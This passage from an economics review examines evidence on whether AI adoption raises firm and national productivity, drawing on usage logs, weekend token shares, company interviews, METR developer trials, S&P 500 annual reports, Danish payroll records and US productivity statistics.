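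The data on workers come from 1,764 organizations and 17.4 million messages, all from the sixth month after adoption. At the average firm, managers and directors made up 24 percent of weekly users, engineers and other technical staff 11 percent, and early-career workers 7 percent. Early-career users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. OpenAI does not know how many people each firm employs in each role, so these shares do not show which groups are most likely to use ChatGPT.

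Software sorted the messages from 973 of the organizations into 60 kinds of task. More than half of active users used AI for help with documents or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Industries differed less in the number of messages than in which tasks people tried at least once. The tasks are varied, but an employee can do most of them alone without changing anyone else's work.

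The study cannot show whether that changes over time, which matters most for the delayed payoff. It tracks token use from month to month but reports tasks and types of worker at only one point after adoption. Chatterji and colleagues also note that their data exclude personal accounts, other companies' AI and programs that firms build on OpenAI's models, and do not measure productivity or changes in how firms work. They conclude that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment".

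### Do AI agents take Sundays off?

If firms ran agents around the clock, token use would be spread evenly over the week, and Sunday's share would be 14.3 percent. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026) tests this with Ramp's token data. Sunday's share of token use fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its share of card transactions, 6.5 percent. The note concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

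This is good evidence against the idea that many firms already run "software factories" day and night, but weaker evidence about how much work AI does alone. If some tokens come from agents running evenly all week and the rest from work that follows office hours, the estimated share from agents depends on how much of the office-hours work is done on Sundays.

| Assumed Sunday share of office-hours work | Tokens from round-the-clock agents, late 2025 | Tokens from round-the-clock agents, summer 2026 |
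|---|---|---|
| 6.5%, as for card payments | 42% | none |
| 4% | 56% | 22% |
| 2% | 63% | 35% |

Card payments may be a poor guide to office work, because hotels and automatic subscriptions charge cards on Sundays too. If office work is rarer on Sundays than card payments are, agents running around the clock could have used a fifth or a third of all tokens in the summer. But that share falls in every row, and one would expect it to rise if autonomous agents were taking over.

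Sunday's share may have fallen because the mix of users changed. Engineers and founders, who often work at weekends, adopted AI agents early. If ordinary office staff joined them during 2026, Sunday's share would fall even if nobody ran fewer agents. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that work requests at night and at weekends are disproportionately for tasks in highly paid occupations. Sunday use probably grew even as its share shrank. The number of Sunday tokens would have fallen only if the weekly total grew by less than 56 percent over those three quarters, which is unlikely given how fast OpenAI's business customers were increasing their use.

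A reader of Kharazian's newsletter raised another objection, that work arrives on weekdays regardless of who does it. An agent that answered every customer's question without help would still be busiest when customers write in. Weekday use can also be highly automated. According to Anthropic's June report, the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post contains a single human instruction, compared with 13 rounds of conversation in the ordinary chat product. If an employee gives that instruction on a Tuesday morning, Ramp's data show weekday use, even though the AI wrote the whole post.

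The weekend test is therefore stronger evidence that people start most AI work than that they supervise it. Settling whether they supervise it would require a record of who started each task and who checked the result. Other firms probably run fewer agents than the customers in Ramp's token data.

### Automation through the programming interface

Firms that build AI into their own software connect to it through a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic labels a use of Claude as *automation* when the user hands over a task with little further input, and as *augmentation* when the user and Claude work on it together. In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* reported that 77 percent of companies' use of Claude through the API was automation.

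People may still have played a part in that 77 percent of the work. If a program uses Claude to draft a reply to a customer and an employee reads the draft before sending it, the request looks fully automated because the employee's check happens outside the exchange with Claude.

The trend since then is unclear. The March 2026 edition, which covers a week in February, found that automation in API use had fallen sharply. The marketing news site PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified. On Claude's website, augmentation rose only slightly, from 52 percent of conversations in November to 53 percent. As with the Census Bureau's questions, a change in measurement can look like a change in behaviour, so the split between automation and augmentation is not yet a reliable indicator of growth.

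In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reports that API customers' use became more concentrated in a few tasks between August and November 2025. Staff who chat with an AI use it for a wide range of tasks, while firms that automate work do so in a few areas where AI already fits. API use grew rapidly over that period, with little sign that it spread to new kinds of work.

One explanation is that complex tasks need company information that the model does not have. The evidence for this is suggestive. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's June report, respondents often said that some tasks would stay beyond AI because it lacks judgment and awareness of context. Workers with at least 15 years' experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their work than first-year workers did, by about 10 percentage points. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers have knowledge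 of their own setting that AI can't easily imitate. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory says that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight more valuable.

These findings do not show that missing data is the cause, because current models might fail at hard tasks even with access to every company file. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same task with and without the company's records. If success depended mostly on having the records, better models alone would do little for firms whose records are scattered or were never written down.

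### What earlier technology left behind

Firms that have already reorganized around one technology may find the next easier to adopt. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tests this with remote work, which many firms took up during the pandemic. He counts how many job advertisements mention remote work or generative AI, using nearly all those posted online in the United States up to September 2024.

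Firms that are good with technology might take up both remote work and generative AI, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Schubert therefore looks at firms under pressure to offer remote work because other employers competing for the same workers were offering it. Where this pressure raised the remote share of a firm's job advertisements in 2021–2022 by 10 percentage points, the share mentioning generative AI in 2023–2024 rose by 0.4 points. The rise was 0.7 points in a comparison of occupations within the same firm.

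Remote work led firms to hire more people with technical and managerial skills, and firms with those skills took up generative AI faster where it suited their work. In calls with investors, executives linked remote work to spending on data systems, cloud access and security, and later mentioned the same things when they discussed AI. Firms that ordered staff back to the office responded more strongly. Schubert thinks they turned to automation partly because they had found remote teams less productive.

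This is some of the best evidence that the costs of adopting AI depend on what a firm has already built. It also complicates the comparison with 2020, because the sudden move to remote work was itself an investment that some firms are now drawing on for AI. Job advertisements, however, only record what firms want from new staff, so they miss employees who use a chatbot on their own. The data also end before agents became useful, and an agent that can build a data system might reduce the advantage of firms that already have one.

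### Where the work gets stuck

An *organizational bottleneck* is a step inside a firm that limits the pace of change, however capable the tool is. Two sets of company records describe such steps in detail. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech summary, reports how often each obstacle came up, as counted by the technology site The Decoder.

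| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Too much AI output to review | 49 |
| Resistance from staff | 43 |
| Need for expert checking and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for range, not to represent the economy. All of them were already Claude customers, so a bank whose lawyers had refused to let it buy Claude could not appear. The list therefore probably understates obstacles that come before purchase, such as regulation and security.

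The second case is Anthropic, where AI agents first worked more hours than employees in March 2026, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the agents worked six times as many hours as employees. That is a doubling about every two months, which shows that use inside one company can grow very quickly. Anthropic, like OpenAI, faces unusually few hurdles to adopting AI, so other firms will probably be slower.

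Amodei describes lawyers and security teams reviewing each purchase before use begins, but approval continues afterwards. A reader of Kharazian's newsletter wrote that AT&T has nearly 500 automated workflows in use, that all began under human oversight, and that each gains more autonomy only when its accuracy reaches the mid-to-high 90s in percent. If that account is right, a better model would reach the required accuracy sooner, but people would still have to assess each workflow. A team that can assess ten a month will add ten a month however many are waiting, so growth would be linear. Better models would remove this limit only if firms let AI do the assessing.

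Data access is the bottleneck that better models seem most likely to ease, because agents can do some of the installation work themselves. But someone still has to grant access, and no model can read what experienced employees know but have never written down. Firms can record more of that knowledge, though this is also a slow complementary investment.

**Review of AI output.** Anthropic's non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spend 80 percent of the time in a Claude session waiting for a person, so a model that worked twice as fast would shorten a session by only 10 percent. One that needed to ask half as often could shorten it by about 40 percent. Not all of the waiting time is lost, since the employee may be busy with another agent.

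More reliable models would do more. Suppose a legal team uses AI to draft 400 contracts a month instead of 40, but can still read only 40. If 5 percent of drafts contain a serious error, the 360 that nobody reads contain 18. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5 percent, they contain about two. The firm might accept that for routine contracts but would not for a merger. Better models can therefore remove the need to review much ordinary work, but review would still limit output where mistakes do serious harm. AI Founders reports that about 19 percent of the uses described in the interviews had produced no business value so far. In about a quarter of those, checking the output had used up the time saved.

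Anthropic's employees use Claude to help manage AI agents. Wilmers and colleagues describe staff building tools to track agents' work, and the share of Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent.

The operations director of a hospitality company told Anthropic's interviewers that an individual has no authority to change how work is done. A worker with a subscription can get faster, but only a manager can remove a step that the next department depends on. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report on the same interviews, describes firms that shelved working automation because staff objected or because it spread the work unevenly. One law firm went back to its old procedure. Most firms avoid the problem by starting small. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study of more than twenty companies, found firms using generative AI to speed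 up near-routine tasks that kept workers from more valuable ones. In the survey behind Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57 percent of organizations used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16 percent used them for processes that cross teams.

A better model can make reorganizing a department more valuable, and so make managers more willing to face objections, but it cannot give anyone the authority to do it. Reorganization can happen quickly inside Anthropic. A team that wrote short texts for the company's website handed the writing to AI in the spring and switched to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Employees there expect such moves, and the company tries to find new positions for people whose jobs are at risk. Staff elsewhere have more reason to resist if they expect to lose their jobs.

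**Liability.** Usage logs do not record who is liable when an AI makes a mistake, so the evidence here is the weakest. The closest measure in the interviews is the 17 mentions of sceptical customers or regulation, and the firms most worried about liability are less likely to have become Anthropic customers. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it would not change who is liable for them. Rapid improvement could also make it harder for firms to learn how often an AI makes mistakes. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so many firms have only a short record of errors for the model they now use.

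## What experiments, company accounts and productivity statistics show

Usage logs record how much work employees give to AI, but not whether their firms produce more as a result. Researchers have looked for that effect in randomized trials, company accounts and national statistics. The gains are clearest in trials of single tasks and least clear in national statistics.

### Trials of AI at work

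In a randomized trial, chance decides who works with AI, so better workers or better firms cannot explain a difference in results. The largest recent trials measured sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes field experiments with millions of users and products at a cross-border online retailer. Generative AI raised sales in most of the workflows tested. The effects ranged from nothing detectable to 16.3 percent, depending on how much the AI added to what the firm already did. The four uses that raised sales were worth about $5 per consumer a year. Returns did not rise and ratings did not fall, so customers do not seem to have regretted the extra purchases.

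These gains appeared during the experiments, without a long delay. The retailer already ran on software, which probably made AI easy to add. But some of the extra sales may have come from rival shops, in which case the retailer gained more than the economy did.

Trials of programming have had more disputed results. Early in 2025, METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects and randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and that the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on programming with AI, the developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. In fact, tasks took 19 percent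 longer when AI was allowed.

That result is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither result rules out no effect.

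METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others from taking part.

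Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours unaided, and AI would save 5 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two. Over all ten, it would save 20 of the 100 hours. If the developer leaves the two tasks where AI saves the most time out of a trial, the trial measures a saving of only 5 percent.

If METR's central estimates are right, experienced developers took about a fifth longer with AI at first, and within a year the returning developers took about a fifth less time with it. That change would fit the early part of fast growth better than delayed gains, since the developers had changed only their own habits. The size of the change is very uncertain because the estimates have wide ranges and some tasks are missing.

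People's own estimates suggest a larger gain. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. That is growth of 54 percent in the first year, with 25 percent expected in the second, so even enthusiastic users do not predict steady exponential growth. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

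Average gains can also hide large differences between people. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people comparable to early-career office workers teach themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and some with traditional materials. The model raised performance on average, but people who were good at questioning it and checking its answers gained far more than the rest, and some of the least skilled did worse than they would have without it. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained. Giving people diagrams of the main concepts narrowed the differences, which suggests that a firm can teach some of the missing skill or build it into standard procedures. If so, part of the gain will come only after training, which takes much less time than rebuilding a factory.

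### Why a faster task may not make a faster firm

Most tasks are only one step towards the finished products a firm sells. Suppose a software feature takes ten working days, with three spent writing code, two reviewing it, and five on decisions, testing and release. If AI halves the writing time, the feature takes 8.5 days, a saving of 15 percent. If the AI also produces more code to check, so that review takes three days instead of two, the saving falls to 5 percent.

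Something similar seems to be happening in software teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times as fast as their output. Faros sells software that measures developers' work, so it benefits when managers worry about these problems. The figures also come from ordinary work, so the rise in bugs might partly reflect harder projects.

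*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial at 66 firms that were Microsoft customers. The trial gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen employees among 7,137 people and changed nothing else. In the second half of the trial, those who used the assistant spent two hours less on email each week and did less work outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of tasks that people did, some of which, such as meetings, depend on other people.

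The two hours may still have had value, since the employees got some of their evenings back. But working less in the evening adds nothing to a firm's sales, and official statistics may miss the change if nobody recorded the extra hours. If firms later cancel meetings or take on more clients, the saved time would become output. Six months is too short to tell whether the result is the start of that delayed gain or a small permanent effect.

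### Factories that lost ground first

The clearest productivity J-curve for AI comes from American manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey, conducted with the Census Bureau, of tens of thousands of manufacturers about 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI in production at first became about 1.3 percentage points less productive than similar firms that did not. They also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, as one would expect of factories changing how they work. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster in later years.

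Firms that expect the largest gains are the most likely to adopt AI, which would make it look better than it is. When McElheran and colleagues corrected for this, the early productivity loss grew to about 60 percentage points, which is hard to believe for a typical factory. Such corrections often rest on a small group of firms that adopted under outside pressure, and those may be the firms least ready for it. The evidence that there is an early loss is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

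The losses fell mostly on older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. This gives some support to the view that new firms will spread AI faster than old ones. The later gains are less certain, because only the early adopters that survived could report them. If ten factories adopt AI and the three with the worst results close, the other seven look successful on average even if AI did nothing for them.

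In 2021, well before ChatGPT, manufacturers were using machine vision and software that predicts machine breakdowns. Their experience is consistent with a delayed payoff from technology that firms must build into a production line. The delay may be shorter for a chatbot or an agent that can do part of its own installation.

### America's largest listed companies

The best evidence on large firms comes from annual reports, where American law forbids companies to mislead investors. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the passages about AI in the reports of 510 companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed American companies, between 2016 and 2025. A language model scored each company's use of AI in each year from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI deeply integrated into its operations and strategy). The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose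 from 5 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025, or about 61 percent a year.

Technology companies account for two thirds of the deepest users. In 2025, 70 percent of software and services companies scored 5, but no bank or insurer did, and 85 percent of banks were still running pilots. These scores rank industries in much the same order as Ramp's payment data, so the measure is reasonable on average. But it depends on what companies choose to write, and Apple, whose phones rely on machine learning, scored 1 in all ten years.

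Yu and colleagues then compared each company's results at different scores, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for conditions that affected all of them in a given year. For companies outside technology, the table compares results at each score with the same companies' results when they scored 1.

| Stage of AI use | Net profit margin | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 1.7 points lower* | 4% lower |
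| Pilot | 2.7 points lower | 4% lower |
| Used in production | 2.4 points higher* | 1% lower* |
| Deep integration | 12.6 points higher | no difference* |

*Too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Profits follow a J-curve, but productivity, measured as revenue per employee, falls during the early stages and then only returns to its starting level. This pattern fits both a J-curve that is still incomplete and a costly project that adds nothing.

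The profit figures should be read cautiously. The average profit margin in the sample is 12 percent, so a gain of 12.6 points would mean that deep AI use doubles a typical company's profits. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached that stage, so one or two exceptional firms could change the result substantially. When Yu and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same sector and year, the early dip in profits shrank to a level that chance could explain, while the gain at the deepest stage rose to 15 points. Companies at that stage also employed about 20 percent more people than before, but this may be because thriving companies can afford both more staff and more AI.

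Comparing each company with itself over time removes some of the selection problem, because a company that has always been well managed does not distort the results. A company that hired an excellent chief executive in 2023, who then raised profits and adopted AI, would still distort them. Yu and colleagues also tested whether a company's AI score in one year was correlated with its results the next, which rules out the simplest case of companies using high profits to fund AI in the same year. They warn that their results remain correlations.

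### Denmark's payroll records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked their answers to the pay and hours that employers report to the government. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots suit well, such as accounting, teaching and software development. On average, users said chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working time. Their pay and recorded hours did not change, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1 percent two years after ChatGPT's release.

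To separate the effects of chatbots from differences in who chose to use them, Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours changed for users and non-users before and after chatbots arrived. They also used differences between employers. Employer encouragement raised the share of workers using chatbots from 47 to 83 percent, so some people used them mainly because of where they worked rather than because they were unusually ambitious. Employers that encourage chatbots may differ in other ways, but if those differences mattered much, pay would probably have diverged before chatbots existed.

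This is strong evidence against sudden change in jobs up to 2024, but much weaker evidence about output. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3 to 7 percent of the time saved turned into higher earnings. A worker who saved 3 percent of her time would earn at most about 0.2 percent more, even if her employer gained the whole 3 percent in extra work. Pay in Denmark also depends heavily on collective agreements, which employers and unions renegotiate only every few years. The records end before agents became useful, so they cannot show whether 2026 was different.

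### What the national figures look like

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annualized rate of 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) gives a revised rate of 2.1 percent for the second quarter and a rate of 3.6 percent for the third, when forecasters had expected 2.8 percent. In manufacturing, the third-quarter rate was only 0.3 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

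Quarterly productivity figures swing widely, so three rising quarters in a row are weak evidence of a take-off. Productivity growth fell from 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.8 percent six months later. Revisions can be large too, as with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of 1.4 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The swings mostly cancel out over a full year. The Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that productivity rose 2.1 percent from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, the same as the rate for 2025 as a whole.

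Productivity has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in 2007–2019 and equal to the average since 1947. The dispute is over how much of the extra 0.6 percentage points a year, which add up to roughly 4 percent of output over six and a half years, came from AI.

### Who sees a take-off

Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve theory, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the take-off was finally visible. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, almost twice its average over the previous decade, and suggested that firms were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. The official figure for 2025 is now 2.1 percent, which removes much of the jump he cited. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls,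 although AI's effects are not clear in the national data.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, is more moderate. In an interview with 冯 (2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*), he estimates that AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, or about an eighth of the extra 4 percent. He expects growth of around 2.5 percent a year and rejects the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

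Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have lost productivity because they hired people to work out how to use AI and have not yet succeeded. Most have not used it seriously. Perhaps 10 percent have learned how to use it and gained a lot. If 10 percent of workers were at firms where productivity had risen 15 percent, 20 percent were at firms where it had fallen 4 percent, and the rest were at firms where it had not changed, national productivity would be 0.7 percent higher. If the struggling firms then caught up with the successful ones, it would be 4.5 percent higher. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small national effect could precede a large one without any improvement in the models.

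### Who doubts it

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, accepts that US productivity growth rose from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022, but argues that the data are too thin to credit AI. Huxiu's Chinese summary, *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), describes the rival explanation, *labour hoarding*. During the pandemic, many employers had such trouble hiring that they kept more staff than they needed. A hotel that kept 110 workers when it needed only 100 could later serve 10 percent more guests without hiring anyone. Its output per worker would rise by 10 percent with no new technology, but it could not repeat the gain.

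The CSIS analysis compared industries to test this. Industries that hoarded more labour during the pandemic later had faster productivity growth, while none of six measures of AI use had a statistically significant link to it. The AI measures might be too crude to detect a small effect, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect of AI than against a small one.

The second piece of evidence is total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms use their workers and machines. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimates that this rose by only 0.07 percent in the four quarters to early 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.5 percent. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD who also spoke to 冯, reached a similar conclusion from his own calculations and says that the AI miracle has not happened.

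Unrecorded reorganization work, which the J-curve theory says can mask productivity gains, seems unlikely to be hiding true growth of 1 percent. To do so, that work would have had to increase by more than 0.9 percent of output in one year, yet most firms that use AI have changed little about how they operate, and most executives report no effect on productivity.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to investment and heavier use of equipment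 and labour. CSIS, by contrast, finds that growth in capital slowed. If investment is the cause, some of that investment is in AI, because companies have spent heavily on data centres. A new data centre can raise national output per hour without changing how anyone in an ordinary office works.

The Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI in its forecasts in February 2026. Huxiu reports that each 0.1 percentage point of annual productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years.

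National figures cannot yet rule out exponential growth in AI's effect. If AI's contribution had doubled every year and reached Furman's total of half a point over 2024–2026, it would have added about 0.07 points in 2024, 0.14 in 2025 and 0.29 in 2026. It would then add 0.57 in 2027, 1.1 in 2028 and 2.3 in 2029, and only the last two would stand out from ordinary variation between years. A steady 0.17 points a year would have produced the same total, so the data fit a small permanent effect equally well.

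### Designs that could tell the paths apart

Researchers could separate these explanations by following firms for longer or by changing what a trial compares.

| Design | Delayed payoff | Small permanent effect | Early part of fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow firms for several years after they adopt | Gains grow with years since adoption | Gains stay small | New adopters gain more in their first year than earlier ones did |
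| Repeat the same firm-wide trial with each new model | Gains depend little on the model | Gains depend little on the model | Gains rise with each model |
| Give some firms AI, and others AI plus help with reorganizing | Much larger gains with help, after some time | Small gains either way | Large gains even without help |

Yu and colleagues have ten years of scores, so they could group companies by years since each began using AI seriously. They now group companies by stage, which mixes a company that reached deep integration in 2018 with one that got there last year. Danish records could support the same test for workers.

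Trials of whole firms would need to be large to detect small gains in productivity. Suppose that firms' productivity typically varies by 20 percent for reasons unrelated to AI. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a gain of 2 percent would take about 1,600 firms with AI and 1,600 without. Detecting a gain of 10 percent would take about 64 of each, so if AI soon transforms ordinary firms, a fairly small trial would show it.

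Getting firms to agree to go without AI may be harder than finding enough firms, as METR learned with individual developers. One solution is to randomize the timing, so that half of a company's branches get a new tool now and the other half get it a year later. The comparison ends when the second half gets the tool, so this design works well for detecting fast growth but is likely to miss gains that take five years to appear.
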